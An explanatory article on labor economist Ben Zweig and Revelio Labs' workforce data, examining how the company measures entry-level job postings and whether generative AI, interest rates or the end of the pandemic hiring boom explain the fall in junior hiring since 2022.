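# Ben Zweig on generative AI and the decline in entry-level hiring

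## Who is Ben Zweig, and what does Revelio Labs measure?

Ben Zweig is a labor economist and the founder and chief executive of Revelio Labs, a company that compiles workforce data from online professional profiles and job advertisements. In 2025 the company's figures entered the debate over whether generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text and computer code on request, is reducing the number of jobs for people starting their careers. Revelio Labs' *Is AI responsible for the rise in entry-level unemployment?* (2025) reported that openings for entry-level graduate roles had fallen by over 35% since January 2023. The meaning of that figure depends on what Revelio counts as an opening and how it decides a role is entry-level.

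Zweig's curriculum vitae (2018) lists a doctorate in economics from the City University of New York, with a dissertation on social mobility, and three years as a data scientist at an emerging-markets hedge fund. He joined IBM's Chief Analytics Office in 2015 and left in 2018 as a Managing Data Scientist leading a team. Since 2017 he has also taught as an adjunct professor at New York University's Stern School of Business, where his subjects include the future of work.

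In Sowash's 2026 podcast interview *AI Slop, Supply & the Search Process*, Zweig said he used to run IBM's "people analytics" team, which used statistics to study the company's own employees. He recalled that each question took about six months to answer, and the answers covered only IBM. A rival such as Oracle would never have shared its personnel data. Revelio tries to use public sources to reconstruct roughly what such a company's personnel database would contain.

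Zweig said most of Revelio's customers work in corporate human resources departments, where they compare their own staffing and pay with those of chosen competitors. Hedge funds buy the data to follow the workforces of companies they track. Revelio's free reports on AI and jobs also advertise the data it sells, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject. That interest favors findings that attract attention, but it doesn't obviously favor gloomy findings over cheerful ones, since clients will pay for either. Zweig also said the company collaborates "a little bit" with the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

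### From profiles to headcounts

Revelio's data comes mainly from LinkedIn profiles, where people list their employers, job titles and dates. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025), written for the company's free monthly US statistics, describes in detail how the company processes this data. For example, an invented profile might list "Paralegal, BofA" and a start date of June 2024.

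Revelio first checks that each profile belongs to one real person. It uses a model to detect signs of a fake account, such as numerals in the name or missing dates, and a second procedure to merge the profiles of people who have more than one. It then links every spelling of an employer's name to a single company, so "BofA" is matched to Bank of America. It also counts subsidiaries with their parent even for the years before a takeover, so that the purchase doesn't look like a burst of hiring. According to Revelio Labs' *FAQs*, Amazon's headcount includes Whole Foods from 2008, although Amazon bought the chain in 2017.

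Job titles are harder, because employers use different names for the same work. An "Apple Genius" does much the same job as a "Retail Sales Associate" at H&M. Revelio removes words such as "senior" from the title. It then uses a language model to convert the rest of the title, the job description, listed skills and career history into a set of numbers. Jobs with similar activities get similar numbers. For the monthly statistics, the company assigns each position to the closest match in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations.

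A separate model estimates rank by averaging three scores, according to Revelio Labs' *Methodologies*: one based on the person's current title, company and industry, one on their job history, and one on their age. Revelio divides the resulting scale into seven levels. Paralegals and accounting interns are typical of the lowest, "Entry Level". Bookkeepers appear at the second, "Junior Level", attorneys at the third, and chief executives at the seventh. The company's 2026 AI Labor Market Tracker, a monthly set of indicators, counts the lowest two levels as junior.

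An entry-level role usually means a job for people starting a career. Revelio defines it as a band on a computed scale, so a job can be entry-level in one sense but not the other. Because age goes into the average, a 50-year-old paralegal may be placed at a higher level than a 23-year-old with the same title. A job advertisement doesn't include a worker's age or career history, so its level presumably depends only on the title and the employer.

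The last step turns positions into totals. Headcount in month *t* follows from the month before:

$$\text{headcount}(t) = \text{headcount}(t-1) + \text{arrivals}(t) - \text{departures}(t-1)$$

The monthly US statistics draw on about 104 million profiles, or roughly 65% of the workforce. They leave out freelancers, the self-employed and companies with fewer than five observed profiles. They also leave out interns, which matters when studying early careers.

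### Postings, hires and headcount

A job posting is an advertised vacancy. It shows that an employer says it wants to hire, but the job may never be filled. Revelio counts a hire when someone starts work at a new employer, so it doesn't count promotions. Headcount is the number of people employed in a company or occupation at a given time.

Job postings, hires and headcount need not move together. For example, an accounting firm with 100 employees might advertise 20 jobs in 2024, hire 12 people and lose 12, ending the year with 100. In 2025 it might advertise 10 jobs, hire 8 people and lose only 3, ending the year with 105. Postings would have fallen by half and hires by a third while headcount grew by 5%, so someone who saw only the postings would wrongly think the firm was shrinking.

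National figures contain similar mismatches. In the 2026 interview, Zweig said that the volume of US postings was roughly flat while rates of hiring and leaving were both very low. He also called postings "anticipatory", meaning that employers advertise based on what they expect the business to need later. This makes postings a useful early signal, but it also means that a change of mind among managers can show up in postings well before it affects anyone's job, or even if it never does.

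Revelio calculates its hiring rate by dividing the number of hires in the past twelve months by the average headcount over the same period. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS)* (2026) put the US rate at 20.9%, or about 21 hires in a year for every 100 people employed. The departure rate was almost the same, at 20.7%.

### Exposure and adoption

AI exposure is the share of a job's activities that AI could perform, whether or not the employer uses AI. AI adoption is a company's use of AI.

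A paralegal's job at a small law firm might consist of ten equally important activities. If AI could do six of them, including summarizing documents and drafting routine letters, and the other four, such as accompanying a client to court, needed a person, the job's exposure would be 60%. Exposure depends only on the work, so it would still be 60% if nobody at the firm used AI and adoption were zero. If that firm stopped advertising for paralegals, automation inside the firm could not be the reason. But the partners might have decided to leave a vacancy unfilled because they expect software to do much of the work soon.

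The example is invented, but law seems to fit the pattern. Revelio Labs' *AI Isn’t Coming for Your Job—Unless You Ignore It* placed legal roles among those with high exposure and low adoption.

In an early version of its measure of AI exposure, Revelio asked ChatGPT which work activities it could do. Lisa Simon, a Revelio economist who also wrote the August 2025 analysis of entry-level demand, gave it a list of 500 activities and asked it to mark each with a 1 if it could do the activity instead of a human and a 0 if it could not. She told it to assume that it could not manage people, deal directly with patients, or do manual work in construction or food preparation. She reproduced the instructions in *Measuring AI exposure using work activities from online profiles and job postings* (Simon, 2024). Revelio now scores about 40,000 activities, each on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and averages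 the scores for jobs, occupations and companies.

These scores involve a good deal of judgment. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* warns that their quality depends on the method behind them, and that readers should look at the assumptions as well as the results. When Revelio introduced its score, it counted activities that AI could perform together with those it could only help with. An auditor's job scored 60%, which is equally consistent with employers needing fewer auditors and with auditors getting through more work.

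Adoption is even harder to observe, and Zweig calls it the hardest part of the question. Revelio looks for mentions of AI tools in profiles and job advertisements. Simon's 2024 list of search terms included ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude, but also Tableau and Power BI, which are mainly used to chart business data, so a worker who only made sales dashboards could count as an AI user. The company has since added models that analyze the text around such terms, and its later studies of adopting companies use other evidence, such as the companies' spending on AI or their advertisements for people to install it.

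### Errors and corrections

Profiles overrepresent office workers, large employers and big cities. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which uses Revelio's data to study software workers, reports that younger cohorts are also overrepresented and that coverage has grown over time. Revelio weights profiles to adjust for uneven coverage. If 90% of engineers in a place have profiles, each of those profiles counts as about 1.1 engineers; if only 25% of nurses do, each counts as four nurses. Revelio also applies multipliers to align its estimates for individual companies with outside figures, such as the staff numbers in their annual filings.

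This works well if nurses with profiles change jobs much as the three-quarters without them do, which is hard to check from profiles. Revelio describes weighting by company, occupation, place and industry, but not by age, so the corrected data could still overrepresent young people within an occupation.

Revelio's data also lag behind actual job changes, because people are slow to update their profiles, especially after a layoff, and Revelio does not see a change until it next collects the page. To correct for this, it compares old snapshots of a company's workforce with later ones, works out how many moves were missing at first, and adds a similar allowance to its figures for recent months. The newest figures are therefore partly a forecast, which Revelio revises as updated profiles come in.

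People also edit past jobs on their profiles. In *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied US profiles with at least 100 connections and found that about one in five users, and 38% of those under 30, had edited the title or description of a job they had already left. (Two of the four authors work at Revelio.) Using 2026 profiles to measure how often AI terms appeared in 2022 job descriptions would overstate the figure by around 30%. These edits are a bigger problem for measures of adoption, which depend on wording, than for headcounts.

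The same vacancy may appear on a company's website and on several job boards, so Revelio treats two postings as one if they share a role, company and city, their dates overlap to within two days, and their text is at least 80% similar. *Understanding the Revelio Labs Datasets*, a University of Toronto guide for library users, explains that a job an employer posts five times on LinkedIn should count once.

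Some postings never lead to a hire, and a few employers post them with no intention of hiring. Revelio estimates how many hires to expect from a posting based on the history of the company, role and region. Its monthly count of active postings is cruder, because it includes any posting open at any point in the month and treats one with no removal date as still open. A forgotten posting can therefore stay in the total.

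### Payroll records and official surveys

Payroll records avoid much of this, since an employer has to keep track of whom it pays. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly payroll records for millions of individual workers at tens of thousands of firms to study employment in AI-exposed occupations. Such records show who is on the payroll with little delay, but they omit vacancies and cover only the firms whose records researchers can obtain.

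The US Bureau of Labor Statistics runs two main employment surveys. One collects payroll data from about 121,000 businesses and government agencies. The other covers about 60,000 households, including people without jobs, whom profiles and payrolls largely miss. Revelio publishes no unemployment rate, but its estimates of monthly job growth track the business survey fairly closely. Revelio reports a correlation of 0.74 in one passage of its methodology and 0.80 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match.

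Estimates that agree over several years can still differ widely in a single month. Claudia Macaluso, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, compared the sources in the bank's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026). For September 2025, the payroll company ADP reported a loss of 32,000 jobs, while Revelio estimated a gain of 60,000. A government shutdown had suspended the official figures that might have shown which was closer. Macaluso also points out that many private estimates rely on official data for their weights, as Revelio's do.

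The official measure of vacancies is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey. It counts only jobs that are open on the last business day of the month and that the employer means to fill within 30 days, so its totals are well below Revelio's. But both series were roughly 30% lower in August 2025 than in January 2022, which is decent support for Revelio's account of openings as a whole. As Macaluso notes, the survey lacks the detailed occupational categories of the private data. It therefore can't be used to test whether postings fell furthest in the junior jobs most exposed to AI.

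## How much did entry-level demand fall, and how was it reported?

In an analysis with Bloomberg, published by Revelio Labs on August 4, 2025, Lisa Simon found that openings for entry-level graduate roles had fallen 35% since January 2023. Employers were posting over 100,000 fewer of these jobs each month. Together, the two figures imply that monthly postings fell from roughly 285,000 to 185,000 by the middle of 2025. Simon counted a role as a graduate job if it typically required at least some college, not necessarily a degree.

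Simon introduced the fall as a change over "the past 18 months", although January 2023 was about two and a half years earlier. A 35% fall is about 16% a year over two and a half years, or about 25% a year over 18 months. Nolan (2025) reported in the Fortune article *AI-driven layoffs are shrinking the job market for recent grads* that entry-level postings on Handshake, a careers platform for students and recent graduates, had dropped 15% in a year. That is closer to the slower rate, but Handshake attracts a different mix of employers, so the comparison is only a rough check.

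Postings for more experienced workers had also fallen since January 2023, but by August 2025 they were recovering slightly while entry-level postings kept falling. Revelio Labs (2025) described postings as especially weak at entry level in its August jobs outlook, as it had in July.

Simon also looked at the five industries that hire the largest share of four-year graduates. Hispanic Engineer lists them as health care and social assistance, professional and business services, information and technology, finance and insurance, and education. Four of the five advertised fewer entry-level jobs in the 2024/25 hiring season than in the previous one. Tech postings fell the most, by about 25%. This is a one-year change, so it isn't directly comparable with the 35%.

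Entry-level demand in tech could have fallen steeply without AI, because borrowing had become more expensive and the economy was uncertain. New graduates also make up a large share of tech companies' hires, so a general cut in hiring would affect them heavily. Simon acknowledged this argument and responded by comparing occupations within industries, since AI can do much more of the work in some than in others.

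### Exposed and less exposed jobs

Simon divided postings into four groups by seniority and AI exposure. If each group's level in January 2023 is 100, these were the levels by mid-2025:

| Type of role | High AI exposure | Low AI exposure | Gap between high and low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level | 60 | 67 | 10% |
| Other | 73 | 84 | 13% |

Entry-level postings fell most in highly exposed occupations, by over 40%, but they also fell by 33% in low-exposure occupations. Entry-level demand as a whole fell by a little over 35%. It would have fallen by 33% if exposed occupations had lost only that much, so their extra loss accounts for only two or three points of the total fall, assuming that the figures cover the same postings.

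AI could still have caused more of the fall than this, because comparing high-exposure and low-exposure jobs can't reveal an effect that both groups share. Low-exposure jobs also contain some tasks that AI can do, and managers may have expected AI to change those jobs too.

Simon claimed more specifically that AI exposure goes with lower demand for junior workers but not for senior ones. The table gives this little support. High-exposure postings ended about 10% below low-exposure ones at entry level (60 against 67) and about 13% below them in other roles (73 against 84). Simon gave the entry-level fall in high-exposure occupations only as "over 40%", and a fall of 42% would make the two gaps equal. But even then, exposure would have made no more difference to juniors than to experienced workers. Juniors did worse than experienced workers in both high- and low-exposure occupations.

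### The regression

The claim about juniors therefore rests on Simon's regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with another while holding other factors constant. She related the number of postings to AI exposure and seniority, controlling for industry, month and a general trend over time. Her article doesn't print the full specification, but a simple equation that fits her description is:

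$$\log(P) = a + bE + cJ + d(E \times J) + \text{trend} + \text{industry} + \text{month} + \text{error}$$

Here *P* is the number of postings for an occupation at a given level of seniority, and *E* is the occupation's AI exposure in units of ten percentage points. *J* is 1 for entry-level roles and 0 for all others. Ten more points of exposure make a difference of *b* for the other roles, where the term with *d* is zero, and *b* + *d* for entry-level roles.

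Simon found that a ten-point increase in exposure was associated with 7% higher demand for other roles and 11% lower demand for entry-level roles. In the equation, *b* would be about 0.07 and *d* about −0.18, and their sum, −0.11, corresponds to the decline for entry-level roles.

As an example, she compared financial controllers, who have an exposure of about 40%, with project administrators, who have about 30%. She estimated that demand for entry-level controllers is 11% lower than for entry-level project administrators, while demand for more experienced controllers is 7% higher than for project administrators with similar experience.

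The example also shows a weakness in the method. A financial controller oversees a company's accounts, which is rarely anyone's first job, so employers would advertise few entry-level controller jobs even if ChatGPT had never existed. Suppose they advertised 100 entry-level jobs a month for project administrators and 89 for controllers in 2022, and the same numbers in 2025. A regression comparing the two occupations would show 11% lower demand in the more exposed one, although neither number had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

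A better test would compare each occupation with its own past. If entry-level postings for controllers had dropped from 89 to 70 after ChatGPT's release while those for project administrators stayed at 100, AI would be a plausible cause. Simon's regression, as she described it, compares occupations with each other and doesn't track each one from before ChatGPT's release.

Its controls have limits too. A general time trend removes a slowdown that affects all jobs equally, but it wouldn't remove a hiring freeze that fell harder on juniors. The industry control, in the simple form above, wouldn't remove a slump that hits tech harder than education, because it adjusts only for the number of jobs an industry usually advertises.

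The difference between levels and changes may also explain a result that Simon admitted could look odd. Postings for experienced workers had fallen further in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, yet the regression linked exposure to *higher* demand for these workers. Simon attributed this result to the controls, which she said let her ask what would have happened without the economy-wide slowdown.

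A simpler possibility is that exposed occupations started with more senior postings. If they had 120 for every 100 in less exposed occupations, falls of 27% and 16% would leave about 88 and 84, so exposed occupations would still have more postings despite losing a larger share. Simon concluded that demand was "holding up" for senior positions with high AI exposure, but by her own count, postings for experienced workers in exposed occupations had dropped by more than a quarter.

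Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also studied job postings. According to IntuitionLabs' summary, they found that junior and senior hiring in highly exposed occupations moved "broadly in parallel", and thought it difficult to blame AI alone for the slowdown in entry-level hiring. That is hard to reconcile with Simon's estimates, in which exposure is associated with lower demand for juniors and higher demand for everyone else.

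Her result could still be right. She had data on individual occupations, which can't be seen in four averages, and a regression that tracked each occupation over time might produce the same result. Revelio examined the exposed occupations again in its 2026 tracker.

### Which workers employers want to use AI

Simon suggested that junior and senior demand differed partly because employers mainly want experienced workers to use AI. She found that the share of postings mentioning AI tools was at least five percentage points lower for entry-level roles than for others. The gap had widened since October 2023 because the share had risen for experienced workers but only modestly, if at all, for juniors.

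She inferred that employers didn't trust junior staff with AI, and called this a missed opportunity because the tools can bring a relative novice's work closer to an expert's. She advised employers to start with entry-level hires, where she expected the largest gains, and told graduates that learning to use AI "isn't optional".

The evidence for mistrust is weak. Employers might leave AI out of advertisements for junior jobs because they assume that recent graduates already use ChatGPT. Advertisements for senior jobs may list more skills of every kind. And if Simon counted charting software such as Tableau as an AI tool, as she had in 2024, part of the gap could reflect demand for experienced data analysts. Her advice to employers may be good, but that depends on how much AI improves the work of junior staff, which can't be determined from job postings.

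### From correlation to cause

Simon wrote that AI "certainly does not explain the whole decline" in entry-level demand. But her article's subtitle was "AI drives a wedge between junior and senior hiring", which presents a correlation as a cause. Journalists could cite the article in support of either a cautious story or a dramatic one.

Bloomberg Law's *Is AI Killing Entry-Level Jobs?* (2025), which appears to be Bloomberg's side of the collaboration, came out five days before Revelio's article and put the causal claim as a question. It opened by describing routine junior jobs as a way for people to learn an industry before taking on much responsibility. Its concern was that if those jobs disappear, the more interesting ones that a new technology creates may be little help to beginners.

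Some outlets used Revelio's figures without treating AI as the only cause. Hispanic Engineer repeated the 25% fall in tech and gave both AI and economic explanations. Quartz's *The career ladder is collapsing. Gen Z is feeling it first* (2025) blamed "AI and a sluggish economy". It cited the 35% fall alongside comments by Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, about how hard it was for young people to find work.

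Quartz, however, dropped the restriction to graduate roles and described the fall as one in "entry-level job listings". The article then described a young person who had applied unsuccessfully to Target, Home Depot and other large stores. Most such jobs don't require any college, so they would fall outside Simon's count.

Shein (2025), in *Will AI Be the Death of Entry-Level Jobs?*, quoted Simon's caveat word for word. But the technology site eWeek also gave the article the title "AI Is Killing Many Entry-Level Jobs", and the article began by saying that entry-level workers were competing with AI and that "technology is winning". Shein presented the research that followed as further proof. The title and the opening both came before the caveat and gave the opposite message.

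Other articles omitted the caveat. In *How AI is changing the nature of entry level work*, Diaz (2026) wrote on the World Economic Forum's website that entry-level postings had fallen by 35% "in large part because of AI", and named Revelio as the source. Simon had never estimated how much of the fall AI caused. Diaz also repeated the phrase about 18 months. Because the article appeared in March 2026, the phrase implied that the decline began around September 2024, about 20 months after the date Simon had measured from.

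Diaz, chief people officer of the IT services company Cognizant, was arguing that employers should keep hiring junior workers, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate the threat to them. Cognizant had hired 25,000 new graduates in 2025 and expected to hire more in 2026.

Outsource Accelerator's *Entry-level jobs evolve as AI handles routine tasks* then attributed the figures to "a report from the World Economic Forum", although the Forum had published Diaz's article as her views alone.

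*"Lean growth" is booming, entry-level careers are not*, an article on the programming site Hackr.io, attributed the fall to AI even more directly. It followed the 35% figure with "The reason: AI is accelerating a structural shift". It also used Powell's remarks to show how serious the fall was, but Powell had mainly blamed a slower economy and employers' reluctance to hire. Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2025), in *Top economists and Jerome Powell agree that Gen Z's hiring nightmare is real*, reported that he thought AI might be a contributing cause but not the main one.

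Fortune published Nolan's article and the one by Lichtenberg and Roytburg about six weeks apart. Neither used Revelio's data, but they show how much headlines about the same job market could differ. In August 2025, Fortune blamed "AI-driven layoffs" in the headline on Nolan's article, but the article itself gave much weaker evidence. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, had linked just over 10,000 job cuts to generative AI in the first seven months of 2025, a little over 1% of the more than 806,000 cuts companies had announced in that time. Nolan also warned that the slowing economy made the effects of AI hard to isolate.

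According to the headline on Lichtenberg and Roytburg's September article, the problem was "not about AI eating entry-level jobs". They quoted Paul Donovan, chief economist at the bank UBS, who pointed out that unemployment among young workers in the euro area was at a record low. He found it implausible that AI would hurt young workers only in the United States.

Later coverage of Revelio's data didn't always lead with AI either. Learning News reported that fewer 2025 graduates had gone straight into work or found jobs related to their degrees, and that real starting pay was the lowest in four years. It described a gradual weakening that began as the post-pandemic hiring surge faded.

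Goryachev (2026), in *AI-Adopting Companies Are Still Hiring. Entry-Level Jobs in AI Fields Are Vanishing*, credited Revelio with finding that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% behind that of their peers. IntuitionLabs attributes the same figure to Stanford's payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, whose November 2025 version reported a 16% relative decline for that age group. Revelio may have found a similar gap in its own profiles, or Goryachev may have credited it with Stanford's result. Either way, the 19% measures employment, so it isn't an update of the 35% fall in postings.

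The articles by Diaz, Shein and Quartz all cite Revelio, but none of them quotes Zweig. They also leave out the explanation he favored, that employers were cutting junior hiring because of what they expected AI to do later.

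## Did Zweig blame AI, interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom?

Zweig blamed AI, but mainly for what employers expected it to do. On Azeem Azhar's podcast *Exponential View* on November 14, 2025, he said it was credible that AI was affecting entry-level work, but he doubted that large companies could replace workers with it so quickly. He concluded that they were "taking safer bets" and giving less weight to gains that were years away.

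Azhar, the host, attributed the drop to "managers' expectations about what AI will do" in his description of the episode. Zweig reached that conclusion by elimination. AI seemed to be having an effect, but companies couldn't have automated the work yet, so expectations were the most likely cause. The claim that AI was having an effect needs support, because interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom could have caused much the same fall. Zweig doesn't appear to have said publicly in 2025 how much he blamed either, though his colleagues at Revelio wrote about both.

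### How each cause would reduce junior hiring

Hiring a trainee is partly an investment. Suppose a firm spends $20,000 training an accountant, who then brings in $11,000 more than they cost in each of the next two years. At an interest rate of 2%, those gains are worth about $21,400 today, which is more than the firm spent on training. At 7%, they are worth about $19,900, which is less. An accountant who needed no training would be worth hiring at either rate. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, the Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023.

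Expectations about AI can change the same calculation. If the interest rate stays at 2% but the partners see a 10% chance that software will soon make the trainee unnecessary and wipe out the later gains, the expected gains drop to about $19,200 and the firm again decides against hiring. This is an anticipation effect, a change in hiring caused by what employers expect AI to do later. The two decisions look identical from outside, and Zweig's remark about discounting the future fits both. Higher borrowing costs are the textbook reason for a company to discount the future more.

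If AI already does junior tasks, the firm doesn't have to guess whether it can. For example, software that prepares routine tax returns makes a trainee less useful from the first week. But this explanation requires the firm to be using the software, which Zweig doubted.

The post-pandemic correction could have reduced hiring without AI. A company that recruited in 2021 for growth that never came can stop hiring until enough people leave. According to Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025), US tech job postings more than doubled between February 2020 and early 2022, but by July 2025 they were 36% below where they were in February 2020. A return to normal would only have brought postings back to their February 2020 level. Companies with surplus staff might post fewer jobs than that for a while, but three years is a long time to do so.

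Headcount followed a similar course. In Revelio Labs' *Tech Brother, Where Art Thou?* (2025), annual growth in tech employment peaked above 5%, began to drop in late 2022 and was close to zero by early 2024.

Low turnover also reduces openings. A firm that wants to stay at 100 employees must hire 20 people in a year when 20 leave, but only 12 when 12 leave, which is 40% fewer. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* explains that this hurts the young most because people with jobs can stay in them, while new entrants depend on vacancies. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* suggests that weak hiring may be the biggest reason for young graduates' difficulties, and notes that tech employment has fallen by only 0.7% since 2023.

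### Testing the expectations argument

If expectations about AI are to blame, junior hiring should fall even at companies that don't use AI, and it should fall most in jobs where new hires take years to repay the employer's investment. It should also recover if AI falls short of those expectations. If interest rates are to blame, hiring should recover when borrowing gets cheaper, whatever happens to AI. The most direct test of the expectations explanation would be to ask managers what they expect AI to do, then see whether those who expect the most cut junior hiring further than similar firms in the same industry. Revelio observes job postings and profiles, so it can't run that test by itself.

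Axios quoted anecdotes from the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's collection of reports from businesses around the country. One IT services firm had "paused hiring plans as it considered using AI instead", which is almost exactly the behavior Zweig described. But a staffing firm in the same region reported that AI had played no part in some larger companies' layoffs. Officials in New York reported weaker demand for marketing staff, partly because AI had already made the work more efficient, which is an effect of existing automation rather than of employers anticipating it.

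Revelio Labs adopted the expectations argument in its 2026 *AI Labor Market Tracker*. The July edition uses an event study, which compares how two groups diverge month by month from a chosen starting date. Postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen relative to the least exposed fifth since October 2022, mostly at junior levels. Because the event study follows occupations over time, which Simon's 2025 regression apparently did not, it better supports the claim that exposed junior jobs fared worse.

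Revelio treats this gap as evidence of anticipation because exposure doesn't depend on whether an employer uses AI. But that only shows that anticipation is possible, since exposed jobs would also lose postings if employers had automated some of the work or if higher interest rates had affected those jobs more.

Revelio Labs put the gap at 29% in its September edition, down from 40% in July. Companies are unlikely to have undone that much automation in two months, so a change in expectations or noise in the data is a better explanation. A few more months of figures would help show which.

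### How much of the fall came before ChatGPT?

Revelio's 2025 figures make it hard to blame AI for the whole decline. In June 2025, active postings for entry-level roles were 50% below their level at the start of 2022, according to Revelio Labs' *Jobs Outlook July 2025* (2025). A month later, Simon reported a 35% fall since January 2023. If the level at the start of 2022 was 100 and the level in mid-2025 was 50, the level in January 2023 must have been:

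$$50 \div (1 - 0.35) \approx 77$$

Nearly half the drop, 23 of the 50 points, had come by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had been available for only about a month. Postings fell 23% during 2022 and about 16% a year after that, so the decline was faster before ChatGPT's release than after it.

This is a rough calculation, because the two series may define entry-level differently. Simon counted new postings for graduate roles, while the July outlook counted all active entry-level postings and didn't mention a restriction to graduates. If graduate postings fell less than others in 2022, less of their decline came early. The starting point, early 2022, was also close to the top of the hiring boom, so part of the 50% decline was a return from an unusually high level.

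J. Wheeler, who wrote the July outlook, didn't mention AI and attributed the weak market to uncertainty over economic policy and the aftereffects of the pandemic. In Wheeler's account, many workers had recently changed jobs and were staying put, and employers who had struggled to find staff were reluctant to lay them off. Hiring and departures had slowed, which kept unemployment steady but left few openings for newcomers.

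In her August article for Revelio Labs, Simon answered the argument about expensive capital by comparing occupations within industries. But a shock can affect some jobs in an industry more than others. When borrowing becomes expensive, a software company may cancel a product that would have taken three years to build, along with its junior programming jobs, but still need someone to answer customers' calls.

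### The dispute over interest rates

The most detailed case for blaming interest rates comes from two economists at Google, a company with an obvious stake in showing that AI hasn't destroyed jobs. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet used more than 238 million US job postings from September 2019 to August 2025. Postings for the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve started raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT came out.

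They argued that the occupations more exposed to AI also tend to be more sensitive to interest rates. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Job postings for exposed occupations also fell further in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the reason.

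Like Zweig, they doubted that companies could have adopted AI so fast. By June 2023, nearly half of the decline in young people's employment in software and customer service had already happened. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version designed for companies, came out only that August. Even in the third quarter of 2025, only 12% of large businesses told the US Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

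Slow adoption of AI is evidence against automation as the cause of the decline, but not against Zweig's explanation, because a manager can postpone hiring after reading a news story about AI. The spring 2022 peak is a bigger problem for his explanation, since few managers can have been cutting back because of a product that didn't exist yet.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also showed how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and nobody is hired or fired for a year, the 25-year-olds leave the 22–25 group and no new 22-year-olds replace them, so the group shrinks by a quarter. Older groups also lose their oldest members, but younger workers move up to replace them. This is a reason for caution about headcounts by age, but it can't explain a fall in junior postings, because workers getting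 older doesn't change how postings are counted. The two economists found that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, with junior postings stabilizing sooner. That contradicts Revelio's results, perhaps partly because the two companies assign seniority differently.

The Stanford economists whose payroll study had prompted the argument replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Using estimates by Gregor Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, they found that AI-exposed jobs were less sensitive to rates on average. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. The economists then split occupations at the median sensitivity to rates. In both halves, young people's employment fell further in the most AI-exposed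 jobs.

Both sides cited Zens and colleagues, whose 2020 research found that monetary policy affects workers in easily automated jobs more. The Google economists relied on this finding, but the jobs that older technology could automate aren't necessarily the ones ChatGPT can do. The Stanford test is more direct, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged that its estimates cover fairly broad occupations and don't separate workers by age. If rates matter mostly because they make trainees a worse investment, an average over all ages could miss the effect.

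They compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, so that a firm-wide hiring freeze would not affect the comparison. Measured this way, the decline in exposed jobs became significant only in 2024, and they conceded that earlier declines were at least partly due to other factors. This is evidence against the idea that ChatGPT upended junior hiring as soon as it appeared. It fits a slower effect, whether from actual use of AI or from expectations that took a year or more to form.

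The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* tracks between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. By then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% since November 2022 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and risen about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower in July 2025. The gap came mostly from reduced hiring rather than from more people leaving.

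Some results in the revision don't fit the other explanations well. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. By November 2022, exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs, so the later decline took them below it. A post-pandemic correction alone should have stopped at that position. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them, which interest rates don't obviously explain.

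But the gap shrinks when the economists control for the education an occupation requires, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Some of the differences between exposed and less exposed jobs also began before ChatGPT. The economists present their results as descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. Payroll records also can't show why a firm didn't hire someone, so they do little to distinguish Zweig's explanation from automation.

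### Revelio's profiles and the earlier decline

Some of the strongest evidence that the decline began earlier comes from Revelio's own data. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), including Simon, examined about 10.6 million profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onward took AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. For the classes of 2021 and 2022, the gap appeared months before ChatGPT's release.

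They also used unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupation. In exposed occupations, the risk began rising in early 2022, then leveled off after ChatGPT came out. But early 2022 was an unusually good time to have one of these jobs, and across states the later risk was comparable to its pre-pandemic level, which looks a lot like the end of a boom. The insurance records miss many new graduates, who often haven't worked long enough to claim.

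Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who went into AI-exposed jobs took longer to find them than their classmates, reversing the usual pattern. But so did graduates who went into high-paying jobs, which suggests the difficulty extended beyond exposed jobs. Frank and colleagues concluded that other forces were already weakening AI-exposed jobs before AI spread. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the "wedge" in the subtitle of Simon's August 2025 article, but it fits her caveat that AI didn't explain the whole decline.

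### What Zweig added in 2026

In the 2026 interview with Sowash, co-host Joel Cheesman asked Zweig whether tech companies were laying people off because they had hired too many during the pandemic. Zweig disputed the premise, saying that tech layoffs were below their historical average and that most layoffs were in manufacturing. In his view, it had been "very fashionable" to attribute tech layoffs to AI because it made companies look efficient.

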